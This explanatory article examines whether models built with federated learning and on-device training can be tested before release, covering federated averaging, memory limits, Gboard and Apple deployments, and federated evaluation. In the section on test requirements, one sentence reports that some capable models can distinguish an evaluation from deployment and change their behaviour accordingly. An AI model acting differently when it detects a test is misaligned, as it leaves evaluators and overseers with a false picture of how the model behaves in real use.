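# Federated learning and on-device training: can the resulting models be tested before deployment?

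## What are federated learning and on-device training, and what does testing before release require?

In federated learning, many parties, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model under a coordinator that never sees their raw data. On-device training means changing a model on the machine where somebody uses it. The two overlap when phones take part in federated learning by training on the device, but hospitals can do federated learning on ordinary servers, and a phone can adjust its own copy of a model without sending anything to anyone. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" for a scheme in which phones kept their data and sent only changes to the model. Developers usually test a model before releasing it. Whether they can still do so with these methods depends on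 where the training happens and whether it stops before release.

The models are mostly neural networks, which are large formulas whose behaviour depends on their parameters, numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training changes these numbers so that the model makes smaller errors on example data. The training program measures the error, called the loss, and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Inference is the use of the model after training to turn an input into a prediction, without changing the parameters.

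On-device inference runs a finished model on the user's device without changing it. Most edge AI (AI that runs on or near the device that produces the data) works this way. On-device inference adds few new problems for testers, because every phone with the same release has the same parameters.

According to the textbook chapter *On-Device Learning*, training on a device takes three to five times as much memory as inference and two to three times as much computation. In the chapter's example of a phone keyboard, a single update to even a minimal language model takes 50 to 100 MB of the 200 to 300 MB that a phone typically allows such an app. Once devices train on their own users' data, their copies of the model diverge and become harder to keep track of. A less demanding way to personalise a model is to leave its parameters unchanged and give it extra input stored on the device, such as a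 reader's favourite topics. Two readers then get different results from identical parameters, which a tester can still examine before release.

Engineers can also reduce the resources needed for training by using an adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen model. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If a layer's parameters form a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers, LoRA leaves that table unchanged and learns a correction to it. It builds the correction by multiplying a 1,000-by-8 table by an 8-by-1,000 table, which together hold 16,000 numbers, 1.6% of the original. The model's behaviour depends on both the frozen part and the adapter, so testing the frozen part alone doesn't show how they will behave together. Adapters also don't remove the limits of a phone. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues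 (2024) put the practical ceiling for federated learning on phones at about 10 to 20 million parameters. They thought methods like LoRA could raise it, but not to models with billions.

The definition of federated learning has changed. The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, required each client's raw data to stay where they were and allowed only updates meant for immediate combination to leave. A client is any phone, hospital or other participant that contributes to training. In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a definition that instead requires clients to keep full control over their data and over which programs may use the data. Encrypted data could then travel to a server whose hardware runs only approved code. The coordinator sees no raw data under either definition.

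Some methods have no coordinator, and clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing on data protection, classes these methods as federated learning, while Avent and colleagues treat them as a separate field. Without a coordinator, testers have no single shared model to examine, only many copies that may not converge.

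### Federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues built out of ordinary gradient steps. Training proceeds in rounds. Avent and colleagues describe a typical round in five steps:

1. The server selects some clients that meet its conditions. A phone usually has to be idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current global model, together with a training program.
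3. Each client trains the model on its own data.
4. The server collects the combined updates, and may drop clients that are slow to report.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round begins.

According to the same survey, training a model on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round.

The server combines the clients' models by a weighted average:

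$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s parameters after local training, $n_k$ is the number of examples it holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients in the round. A client with twice as many examples counts twice as much.

Suppose the global model has a single parameter, which stands at 1.00 when the round begins. Three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. They train separately, and their copies of the parameter end at 1.10, 0.90 and 1.20. The server computes

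$$0.1\times 1.10+0.3\times 0.90+0.6\times 1.20=0.11+0.27+0.72=1.10$$

and 1.10 becomes the new global value. A plain average of the three would have come to about 1.07, so the weighting pulls the result towards the largest client.

The server can compute this weighted average without knowing any one client's value. It needs only the sum of each value multiplied by its number of examples, which is 1,100, and the total number of examples, which is 1,000. Engineers can therefore combine federated averaging with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server the sum of the updates but no single update, and with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how far one person's data can change the result.

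For the client with 300 examples, training on its own data lowered the parameter from 1.00 to 0.90, but the round raised it to 1.10. The new model may well be better on average but worse for that client. Avent and colleagues remark that once clients differ, it is no longer clear that every example should count equally, and they mention limiting any one user's contribution as an alternative.

Federated averaging reduces the number of communication rounds by letting each client take many training steps before the server averages the clients' models. McMahan and colleagues compared it with a simpler baseline, in which each client computes one gradient per round and the server averages the gradients and takes one step. The baseline works, but every step requires a round of communication, and the researchers expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less. In their largest experiment, they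 trained a next-word predictor on 10 million social-network posts, grouped by author into more than 500,000 clients. Federated averaging reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 for the baseline.

Averaging two good neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two recognisers of handwritten digits that had started from different random parameters. When both started from the same parameters and then trained on different sets of 600 digits, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging resembles the second case, because every client in a round starts from the same global model.

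Very long local training could stall or reverse progress on a model trained to predict text from Shakespeare. Extra local training also saved fewer rounds when clients' data had little in common. For one digit recogniser, it cut the number of rounds by a factor of up to 35 when each client held a random sample, but by a factor of less than 3 when most clients held examples of only two of the ten digits.

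### Phones, institutions and their data

Federated learning has two main settings. Cross-device learning runs on very many small, unreliable devices, and cross-silo learning runs on the servers of a few institutions. The table follows Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones or other devices, up to ten billion | Organisations or data centres, typically 2 to 100 |
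| Availability | Only a fraction at any time, often varying with the hour | Almost always available |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | The server can address each client by name |
| Participation | Usually once in a training task | Possibly in every round |
| Reliability | 5% or more of clients drop out of a round | Relatively reliable |
| Division of the data | By example | By example or by feature |

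Division by feature means that clients hold different facts about the same people. For example, a bank and a shop in the same town might hold different data about the customers they share. Client numbers for each setting are approximate. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds of organisations in the cross-silo setting, and stresses that computing power and communication are more limited on devices.

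The row on identity matters most for testing. If a model trained by twenty hospitals fails on one type of scan, the engineers can ask a named hospital to check its own records. They can't do the same with a phone that joined one round last week, because the server cannot look it up.

In both settings, the clients' data differ in several ways. People write the same word with different slants and strokes. Photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos. In winter, snow covers parked cars in some regions but not others. Two people who type the same phrase may want different next words, and some people type far more than others. These differences do not all need the same remedy. If only the handwriting varies, one model can in principle learn to read all of it. If two people want different words after the same phrase, no single model that sees only the phrase can be right for both,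 and Avent and colleagues conclude that some form of personalisation may be essential.

The clients that take part in training are also a skewed sample of users. Phones tend to be idle and charging at night, so the ones available at any given hour cluster in certain time zones. McMahan and colleagues give the example of American and British English speakers, whose phones are plugged in at different times. Training may also need more memory than inference, in which case some cheaper phones run a model they could not help train. A test that draws on the same available clients will have the same skew.

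### What a test before release needs

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before users rely on it, with the power to withhold it. It requires a fixed version of the model, test data that resemble real use, enough access to run the tests, and a point at which someone decides whether to release the model. These requirements also apply outside federated learning, but conventional development meets some of them so routinely that developers rarely list them.

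A fixed version, or release candidate, matters because a test result applies to one set of parameters. If the parameters change afterwards, the old score is only a guess about the new model unless someone can justify why it still holds. That may be easy for a tiny change but hard for a large one.

Realistic test data are hard to get even in ordinary development. McMahan and colleagues turned to federated learning partly because the language of private messages is so unlike Wikipedia, and photographs on people's phones are so unlike those on public websites. A substitute data set that is too poor for training may also be unsuitable for testing. Some faults will not appear with any prepared data set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents relying on outdated information, which may appear only in real use. According to the press release for that report,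 AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish an evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, which is another reason to make tests resemble ordinary use. These last two findings concern capable general-purpose systems and apply weakly, if at all, to a keyboard model with a few million parameters.

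Besides having a copy of the model, a tester must be able to run it on chosen inputs, see individual outputs and trace faults to their causes, which often lie in the training data. Federated learning restricts this tracing by design. The European Union's briefing points out that nobody can directly compare one client's data with another's or inspect the whole training set. It may also be hard to judge whether a given source is credible.

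The decision point is the moment at which somebody can refuse to release the model. Cross-device learning can still have one, even though phones receive the model in every round. In the process that Avent and colleagues describe, the versions that phones download during training are temporary and make no predictions that the user sees. A badly chosen setting can easily produce a bad model during training, so users get only a version that has gone through a separate launch.

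### Three arrangements

How hard these needs are to meet depends less on the algorithm than on whether training ends and what happens to the model afterward. There are three arrangements to distinguish.

**(A) Train across clients, freeze, release.** After the server has run its rounds, the engineers choose one version of the global model, stop training, and send everybody the same parameters. This is the usual form of federated learning, and it keeps both the fixed version and the decision point. Avent and colleagues list the chance to do manual checks before deployment as one reason to prefer a single model. The test data and the access are at risk, because the most realistic examples are on the clients, where the tester cannot read them. In federated evaluation, engineers send the candidate to clients that took no part in training and collect only combined results. This tests the model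 on real data, but a combined score can hide a client for which the model got worse, like the one with 300 examples above.

**(B) Release a shared model that each device then adapts.** Development is the same as in arrangement A until launch. Each device then trains its copy further on local data before the user relies on it, changing either the whole model or an adapter. The shared model can go through every test that a frozen one can, but people use personalised models that don't yet exist at the time of the test, so the requirement for a fixed version may not be met. The decision point still works for the shared model, but it comes too early for the personalised ones unless each device runs its own check. Test data and access are also harder to get, because realistic data for one person's model are that person's data, and the model is on a private phone.

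There is some evidence that a good shared model does not guarantee good personal ones. Avent and colleagues cite experiments in which models with the same structure and performance, trained in different ways, differed greatly in how well they could be personalised. Training for the best global score may even make later personalisation worse. Avent and colleagues also found no work that set out a comprehensive measure of success for personalised models. It is unclear, for instance, whether a small gain for every client is better than a larger gain for some. Testers could check the adaptation procedure by running it on many sample users and examining the resulting models. The results would apply to new users only as far as the sample resembles the people who will use the product, so the problem of getting realistic data arises here too.

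**(C) Devices keep learning and pooling updates with no release step.** This arrangement combines federated learning with continual learning, which is training that goes on after release as new data arrive. Each new global model goes into use as soon as the server produces it, without waiting for approval. A company that retrains its model every month and tests each version before launch is repeating arrangement A instead.

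Testers may therefore lack both a fixed version and a decision point, however good the tests are. The test data are also less likely to stay representative than in arrangement A, because people's habits and the set of active clients change, so a sample that matched real use in spring may not match it in autumn. A tester may be able to copy the global model from the server at any moment, but the model will soon change. If the evaluation takes a week and the model changes every night, the results will be for a model that is seven versions old. According to the European Union's briefing, a system that trains on its operating data needs continuous validation and testing.

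## How much training now happens on devices?

More phones are running AI models, but there is little evidence that more phones are training them. Google has published the most about training on phones, and in 2026 it moved training for its keyboard to protected servers. In recent experiments, small devices still train small image recognisers, while some phones now run language models with billions of parameters.

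The difference matters to testers because the difficulties of arrangement B arise only where devices change the parameters after release.

### What Google, Apple and Meta deployed

Most of the published history concerns Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android. Federated learning for Gboard began as a proof of concept in 2017 and gained formal differential privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), by the keyboard's developers, describes federated models that suggested words, corrected typing and completed sentences.

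Other features and companies followed. The table combines examples from Daly and colleagues (2024) and from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Each year is the date of the description cited there, so the feature may have launched earlier or later.

| Company | What phones helped to train | Year of description |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Next-word prediction in Gboard | 2018 |
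| Google | Emoji suggestions in Gboard | 2019 |
| Google | Smart reply, which offers short answers to messages | 2020 |
| Google | Smart text selection, which guesses how much text a user wants to select | 2021 |
| Apple | Models for personalised speech recognition in Siri and for the QuickType keyboard | 2021 |
| Google | Detection of spoken keywords for virtual assistants | 2022 |
| Meta | Models trained with Papaya, the company's federated learning system | 2022 |

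By late 2024, Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models that combined federated learning with differential privacy. Apple had also used data on phones to identify iconic scenes for its Photos app. Daly and colleagues classed this as federated analytics, which computes statistics across many devices and doesn't require training a model.

It is harder to establish which training still runs on phones in 2026. The clearest case at Google is Gboard, whose new system is in production. Phones now upload encrypted training examples to servers, which compute the gradients that phones used to compute. The servers use trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected hardware that runs identifiable code on data its operator cannot read. This change doesn't show whether Google still trains its models for text selection, smart reply or spoken keywords on phones.

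The descriptions from 2021 and 2022 show that Apple and Meta built systems for training on phones, but not whether either company still uses its system in 2026, or how much. Papaya is a training system rather than a feature, so we can infer little from its existence about how many Meta products relied on it. Apple's "personalised speech recognition" could mean that each phone trained its own copy of a model, as in arrangement B, or that phones helped to choose settings for a model that Apple personalised in some other way, and a tester would need to know which.

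The spread of federated learning is a poor measure of how much training happens on devices. According to Google Research's *Synthetic and federated*, all the production language models in Gboard that learned from user data used federated learning with differential privacy. When phones computed the gradients, this meant that the models trained on phones. But under the broader definition of federated learning that Daly and colleagues proposed in 2024, the same statement can be true even if servers do all the training.

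### Running models on phones

The trend in on-device inference is clearer. In July 2026, Google announced a version of its Gemma 4 E2B model for the Tensor chip in Pixel phones. According to Android Authority's *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (2026), apps can use the model without an internet connection. Google demonstrated offline assistants on the Pixel 10 that plan trips, suggest recipes and control smart home devices. The phone can also identify plants in photographs and transcribe lectures offline.

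None of these uses requires the phone to change the model's parameters. Google has also released versions of Gemma 4 made with quantisation-aware training, which prepares a model to work with less precise numbers so that it takes up less memory. Developers do this training before release, and the phone only runs the finished model.

An assistant can also become more personal without any training. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) announced a protected area of the phone that can hold information from a user's emails, messages and calendar. Google also plans to run models inside it. An assistant could then look up and summarise the user's appointments, and only the finished answer would leave the protected area. A tester would still have to consider how the model behaves when its input contains private information.

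Inference is moving to servers as well as to phones. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024), Google's Private AI Compute (2025) and Meta's Private Processing (2025), phones send requests that are too demanding for them to protected servers, which run large language models for tasks such as summarising text or generating images. Training reaches the limits of a phone much sooner than inference does.

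### How much memory training needs

To run a model, a phone has to store its parameters. To train one in the ordinary way, it has to store four numbers for each parameter:

- the parameter itself
- its gradient
- a running average of its past gradients
- a running average of the squares of those gradients

The two averages belong to Adam, a common method for choosing the size of each training step. At 4 bytes per number, training takes 16 bytes per parameter:

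$$15\text{ million}\times 16\text{ bytes}=240\text{ MB}$$

$$1\text{ billion}\times 16\text{ bytes}=16\text{ GB}$$

The smaller model would use most or all of the 200 to 300 MB that a phone typically allows a keyboard app. The larger one would need more memory than many phones have.

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that each layer of the network passes to the next. During inference, a phone can discard most activations soon after using them, but during training it has to keep many of them until it has computed the gradients. The memory they take up grows with the length of the text or the size of the image, and with the number of examples the phone processes at once.

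There are several ways to save memory. Plain gradient descent, the basis of federated averaging, doesn't need the two running averages, so it takes 8 bytes per parameter instead of 16. A larger saving comes from compressing the model, freezing it and training only an adapter. Suppose a model has 1 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) each, and an adapter with 10 million trainable parameters:

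$$1\text{ billion}\times 0.5\text{ bytes}+10\text{ million}\times 16\text{ bytes}=500\text{ MB}+160\text{ MB}=660\text{ MB}$$

This is about 24 times less than 16 GB. The table applies the same arithmetic to both model sizes, with an adapter that has 1% as many parameters as the model. It leaves out activations and the small amount of extra data that compression needs.

| | 15 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
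|---|---|---|
| Run the model at 4 bits per parameter | 7.5 MB | 0.5 GB |
| Run the model at 4 bytes per parameter | 60 MB | 4 GB |
| Train every parameter by plain gradient descent | 120 MB | 8 GB |
| Train every parameter with Adam | 240 MB | 16 GB |
| Train an adapter on a frozen 4-bit model | 9.9 MB | 0.66 GB |

An adapter does less to reduce the rest of the work. The phone still has to run every training example through the whole frozen model, then work backwards through the frozen layers to compute the adapter's gradients, which requires keeping many of the activations in memory. A phone with room for the 660 MB might therefore still run out of memory during training or take too long to finish.

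This helps explain the ceiling of about 10 to 20 million parameters that Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 and attributed to the limits of both networks and devices. When McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging in 2016, their main concern was how much communication training required. By 2024, the Google researchers had found that phones' memory and computing power had become the main bottleneck for large models.

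The 2024 figure describes Google's experience at that time, not a permanent limit. Phones may have improved since then, and a phone that already stores a model for inference wouldn't have to download it again to train an adapter. But Google's 2026 system computes gradients on servers rather than phones, so its success isn't evidence that phones can now train larger models.

Devices can still run much larger models than they can train. Judging by its name, Gemma 4 E2B uses about 2 billion parameters at a time, which is 100 to 200 times the 2024 ceiling. Storing them at 4 bits each would take about 1 GB, while training them all with Adam would take 32 GB, not counting activations.

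### Experiments on small boards

Researchers are trying to bring training to devices with less memory than a modern phone. A group at MIT developed one method, the Federated Tiny Training Engine (FTTE), for devices such as sensors and smartwatches. Tenison, Murphy and colleagues point out in *FTTE* (2025) that training fails, rather than just slowing down, on a device with too little memory, so the shared model learns nothing from that device's data.

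FTTE starts with a model pretrained on a public image dataset. Each client reports its available memory to the server, which uses the smallest amount as the limit for all clients. The server then searches for the set of parameters that should improve accuracy most when trained within that limit, and freezes the rest. Every client trains the same parameters, so clients with more memory don't gain extra influence by training more of the model.

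The server also avoids waiting for the slowest clients. In the experiments, it combined updates as soon as ten had arrived. FTTE gives less weight to an update that is both late and very different from the current model:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{1}{1+\text{age}\times\text{variance}}$$

Age is the number of communication steps since the client's last update, and variance measures how much the new update differs from the global model. An update with an age of 4 and a variance of 0.25 gets a weight of one half. An update of the same age that hardly differs from the global model keeps almost its full weight.

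Tenison and colleagues tested FTTE mainly in simulation. Most runs had 100 clients, half of them delayed by up to 30 seconds, and the largest had 500. Each client had a memory budget of 64 MB. On average, FTTE needed 81% fewer rounds than federated averaging to reach a target accuracy, 80% less memory on each client and 69% less data per exchange. For one small image recogniser, it needed 705 rounds instead of 5,000 when the clients had similar data, and 1,431 instead of 5,000 when their data differed greatly.

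The 81% is measured in rounds, which don't all take the same time or energy, though it is often described as a gain in speed. The comparison also stops once federated averaging reaches the accuracy that FTTE achieved, although federated averaging may later exceed it. In MIT News' *Enabling privacy-preserving AI training on everyday devices*, Tenison acknowledged that FTTE gives up some accuracy for speed, but thought a small loss could be acceptable in some applications.

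The test on real hardware was much smaller than the simulations. The researchers connected four Raspberry Pi 5 boards (small, cheap computers) and trained three image recognisers on photographs from ten categories. The models reached 70% to 72% accuracy in 13 to 19 rounds. These round counts aren't comparable with those from the simulations, because with only four boards each round could cover a much larger share of the data. The researchers didn't report training time, energy use or results from a competing method on the boards.

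Each board also had 16 GB of memory, about 250 times the 64 MB budget in the simulations. The test shows that the software works on real boards, but it is weak evidence that FTTE would work on a device with very little memory. MIT News described the test network as having devices of varying capability, but the paper describes four boards of the same model with the same memory. The researchers plan larger tests on real hardware.

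*EFFEKT* (Caligiuri, Barbato and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on real devices and measures more of the resources it used. The method divides the training between clients and a server. The server holds a large image model with about 300 million parameters, and each client has a small one with about 2.5 million. Both models turn an image into the same kind of numerical summary, which a final part, called the head, uses to name what is in the image.

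A round of EFFEKT works as follows:

1. The server sends the small model to a few clients.
2. Each client trains only the head on its private images and returns it.
3. The server uses the returned heads and a set of public images to train a LoRA adapter for the large model.
4. The server averages the heads, then adjusts the small model and the adapter so that the two models' summaries still match.

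The clients therefore do only a small part of the training. A head takes up about 3.7 MB, or a little under a million parameters if each takes 4 bytes. The server trains the 1.57-million-parameter adapter and does all the work that involves the large model.

In their simulations, Tenison and colleagues found that training only the last layer used slightly less memory than FTTE but lowered accuracy by up to 7%. EFFEKT trains only the head on the device and uses the server to try to compensate for the limits of that approach, which requires suitable public images. When Caligiuri and colleagues replaced images related to the clients' task with a general collection, accuracy fell considerably.

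The researchers ran the test on real devices using twelve boards, each with at least 4 GB of memory: three Raspberry Pi 4s, three Raspberry Pi 5s, five Nvidia Jetson Nanos and one Jetson Orin Nano. The boards trained a classifier to recognise car models over 300 rounds, with two or four boards active in each round and without using their graphics processors. This took about four days. A simulation of the same task with 100 clients and 500 rounds took about 15 hours on one server graphics processor.

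Training on the boards gave almost the same accuracy as a simulation with the same number of clients. With two active boards per round, both models identified 39.5% of the cars correctly on the first guess. With four, accuracy was 39.8% on the boards and 40.0% in the simulation. This supports using simulations to predict accuracy, at least for this method. Time, energy and the chance that a device will disconnect still have to be measured on real hardware.

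A full run with two active boards per round used about 3.5 kWh. Over four days, that averages about 36 watts for the whole cluster, or 3 watts per board. The researchers' power readings, 2.1 watts for the Raspberry Pis and 3.3 watts for the Nvidia boards, fit this total only if they are averages for a single board. Even then, the six Nvidia boards should have used more energy than the six Raspberry Pis, but the researchers reported that they used less. The total is best treated as a rough estimate.

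On average, each client received 47.9 MB and sent 3.7 MB. These figures probably describe a single round, since the amount sent matches the size of one head. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second, and at that speed sending a head would take about four seconds. Communication therefore takes little time compared with four days of training.

### Which training stays on devices

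Neither experiment had to work around people using the devices, which is the main practical difficulty with training on phones. The boards in the EFFEKT test had mains power and a local network connection, and nobody needed them for anything else. Gboard set the usual conditions for training on phones, according to Google's help page: the phone must be charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use.

These conditions protect the owner's battery, but they make training hard to schedule. In Google's earlier system, the server had to decide how long to wait for the phones in each round. The longer it waited, the more phones dropped out, so engineers invited more phones than they needed. Meta's Papaya reduced the problem by accepting each phone's update whenever it was ready and giving the updates different weights when adding them to the global model.

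Differential privacy further complicated the timing. To limit any one person's influence, Google allowed each phone to contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. Engineers had to make this period long enough to provide the privacy guarantee Google wanted, but short enough to leave enough phones for each round as the number available rose and fell over the day.

Battery use would also limit long training runs away from a charger. EFFEKT's 3.5 kWh comes to about 290 watt-hours per board. A typical phone battery holds roughly 15 to 20 watt-hours, so this would take 15 to 20 full charges. A phone might do the same work more efficiently, and in a network of millions each phone would do only a small share of it, but a phone training its own model would have to do all of it.

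Memory affects which devices can take part in training. FTTE sets its memory limit to suit the weakest device, which lets more devices contribute but leaves fewer parameters to train. The alternative is to leave out cheaper devices. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, which announces the new server system, gives better device coverage as one reason for moving computation to the server, along with speed and accuracy.

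The training best suited to devices is therefore small and local, such as adjusting the last part of a model or a small adapter to one user's data. It can run while the phone charges, without waiting for other phones. Training a larger shared model on phones is harder to justify if the company can use protected servers and users accept that their encrypted data will leave the device. For users or organisations that may not accept this, training on the device remains useful despite its drawbacks.

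Gboard's move to servers changes where its models are trained, but Google can release them under arrangement A in either case. Small local adjustments are more likely to lead to arrangement B.

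## How is a federated model tested before it is released?

Under arrangement A, engineers can test a federated model in much the same order as any other. They simulate the training on substitute data, train several versions across clients, test them on a server and then on clients' own data, and try the best version on a few users before releasing it to the rest. According to Avent and colleagues, the final launch process usually doesn't depend on how the engineers trained the model.

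*Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) gives one of the fullest accounts of this testing. It describes how a small model that Google built for its Gboard keyboard in 2018 went from simulation to live use. Gboard already suggested web searches as people typed, such as a search for a restaurant they had just mentioned. The new model estimated how likely a user was to tap each suggestion, so that Gboard could hide the weak ones. Gboard no longer trains its models on phones, but most of the tests would also work for a model trained on protected servers.

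### Simulation on substitute data

The engineers couldn't see any real training examples, so they generated artificial ones. These reproduced a few broad facts, such as the overall share of suggestions that people tapped and the tendency of some users to tap more than others. They also used a handful of examples they had written themselves or people had donated. If training recovered the patterns the engineers had put into the data, the method worked as intended. The simulation couldn't reveal patterns in real use that nobody had thought to include.

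For language models, engineers can use public text instead. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of using Wikipedia text in place of text typed on a phone. The simulated clients ran the same code as real phones, so engineers could find faults in the training program and choose its settings. More recently, Google Research has described privacy-preserving synthetic data for mobile language models, which could make such simulations more realistic.

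A faulty training program could also use too much memory on people's phones or crash on older software. Google's 2019 system accepted a program only if it met four conditions:

- Its code was open to audit, and other engineers had reviewed it.
- It passed its own tests in simulation.
- It used a safe amount of memory and other resources for the intended phones.
- It worked in an Android emulator with every software version it claimed to support.

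These checks come before training, when the finished model doesn't exist yet, but some researchers call this stage "testing" and the next one "deployment". *Flotilla* (2025) sets out a lifecycle in which engineers first test the training process on clusters or cloud machines, then "deploy" the model and training software to real devices. In *Pre-Deployment Complexity Estimation for Federated Perception Systems*, Solaiman, Islam and colleagues (2026) use "pre-deployment" for an estimate of how hard a training task will be. A developer who reports that a federated system passed its tests before deployment may therefore mean only that the training software worked.

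### Tests on the server

After the simulation, engineers start several training tasks with different settings and choose the best results as candidates. For the search filter, Google aimed for 100 phones in each round. The project didn't use secure aggregation, but even if it had, the engineers would have received the finished parameters.

The filter was simple enough for the engineers to read those parameters directly. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each piece of information about a suggestion by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The engineers checked that the weights for different search topics were plausible, that weights changed smoothly from one range of a measurement to the next, and that common features had larger weights than rare ones. They also noticed that one measurement had a weight of zero over most of its range. They had set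 the range too wide, and narrowing it made later versions more precise.

Nobody can check a neural network with millions of parameters this way, so engineers mostly run it on test examples. The right examples aren't always obvious, especially for a language model without a single fixed task. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) compared several tests of pre-training, the long first stage of training, when a model learns from general text.

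The researchers used 27 models with 16 million parameters each. One was trained centrally and 26 were trained with federated learning, using different methods of choosing the training settings. All the models learned from the same text, which the researchers had divided among 800 simulated clients. The researchers ranked the models by their perplexity on test text from all the clients. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. A perplexity of 200 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 200 equally likely tokens. The central model scored 89, and the federated models scored between 216 and 384.

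The researchers wanted to know which other tests would rank the models similarly. For some tests, they trained each model further on the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tasks, and scored its answers. For others, they measured the model's perplexity on the GLUE text without using the tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between each test and the reference ranking. A value near 1 or −1 means a close relationship, and one near 0 means almost none.

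| Test | Rank correlation with reference perplexity | Sign if the test agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on GLUE text, with no further training | 0.93 | Positive |
| Perplexity on GLUE text, after further training on such text | −0.14 | Positive |
| GLUE score after training the whole model on the tasks | −0.25 | Negative |
| GLUE score after training only the model's last part | 0.38 | Negative |

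The signs differ because a good model has low perplexity but a high GLUE score. Großer and colleagues describe training only the last part as the task-based test with the highest correlation. But that correlation is positive, so models with worse perplexity tended to get slightly better GLUE scores, and the test ranked the models in roughly the wrong order.

When the researchers trained every part of each model on the tasks, all 27 models scored between 50.0 and 53.1. Five models that started from random parameters, without pre-training, scored between 50.9 and 52.6. The task training hid almost any difference that pre-training made. Cutting the task data by 90%, 99% or 99.9% didn't restore the reference order among the five models they tried this on.

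The direct perplexity test succeeded partly because the reference ranking also used perplexity. The models were small, so the results may not hold for larger ones. The study supports testing a release candidate on the task it will perform, which for a keyboard is predicting the next word. It supports training the candidate further before the test only if users will also train it.

### Federated evaluation

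Tests on a server can't show how well a keyboard model predicts private messages. Federated evaluation can, because it runs on the phones that hold them. For a next-word predictor, it could work as follows:

1. As people type, the keyboard saves some examples on each phone and deletes them after a set time.
2. The server sends the candidate to a sample of phones, with instructions on which examples to use and what to measure.
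3. When the phone is idle and charging, it gives the model the beginning of a saved sentence and asks for the next word.
4. The phone compares the prediction with the word the user typed next.
5. After repeating this for its other examples, the phone returns a summary, such as 60 correct predictions out of 400.
6. The server combines the summaries. The phones' copies of the model stay unchanged.

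The search filter also had a source of correct answers, because the phone recorded whether the user tapped or ignored each suggestion. These records can be used to test a filter that removes suggestions, but they can't show whether someone would have tapped a suggestion that never appeared. Keyboard records can similarly favour the old model, because people sometimes accept the word it offers instead of typing another.

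*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's system for evaluating models on its devices. Apps saved a random sample of interactions on the device, and only people who had opted in took part. Each device periodically downloaded a list of tasks and chose one that suited its hardware, software and saved data. It then fetched the model, ran the test and sent back the results. Users could inspect what their device had shared. Apple removed names and network addresses from the results but stored each device's results separately. Google's 2019 system instead combined results in memory and stored only the totals.

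Speech recognition was harder to test because the devices had no correct transcripts. If users corrected some transcripts by hand, the saved examples would consist mainly of errors that people had noticed. Apple instead used a second model that estimated how likely each recognised word was to be correct:

$$\text{estimated error rate}=100\times(1-\text{average confidence})+\text{correction}$$

The correction allows for words that the recogniser missed. On 3,654 human-transcribed requests that Apple held centrally, the actual error rate was 12.0% and the estimate was 12.1%. On users' devices, the estimate was 14.4% with 10,000 requests, 13.2% with 100,000 and 13.1% with 300,000. Paulik and colleagues concluded that they needed at least 100,000 requests for a stable result. They traced the remaining gap of one percentage point to the central test set, which was easier than real use because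 Apple had removed recordings that contained only background noise.

Testing a candidate on clients kept out of training shows how well it works for new users, while testing it on unused examples from the training clients shows only how well it works on new text from the same people. Google didn't strictly separate training clients from test clients when it tested the search filter. Yang and colleagues expected less than 0.1% of clients to overlap, because each round used a small share of the phones.

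The time of day had a larger effect. The filter's errors were higher during the North American day, when fewer North American phones were charging and more of the participating phones were in or around India. Those phones were set to US English, so Google's system included them in the target group. A candidate tested at noon could therefore look worse than an identical one tested at midnight. Engineers can avoid this by testing both models over the same hours, preferably on the same phones.

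### Combining the clients' results

The usual way to combine scores is a weighted average, like the one that combines parameters in federated averaging:

$$M=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}M_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the score on client $i$, and $n_i/n$ is that client's share of the test examples. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and the model gets 80%, 90% and 70% of them right. The weighted average is

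$$0.1\times80+0.3\times90+0.6\times70=77\%$$

This is the same accuracy that engineers would get by pooling the data, because the model makes 80 + 270 + 420 = 770 correct predictions out of 1,000. Giving every client equal weight would produce 80%, which measures how well the model works for the average client rather than on the average example.

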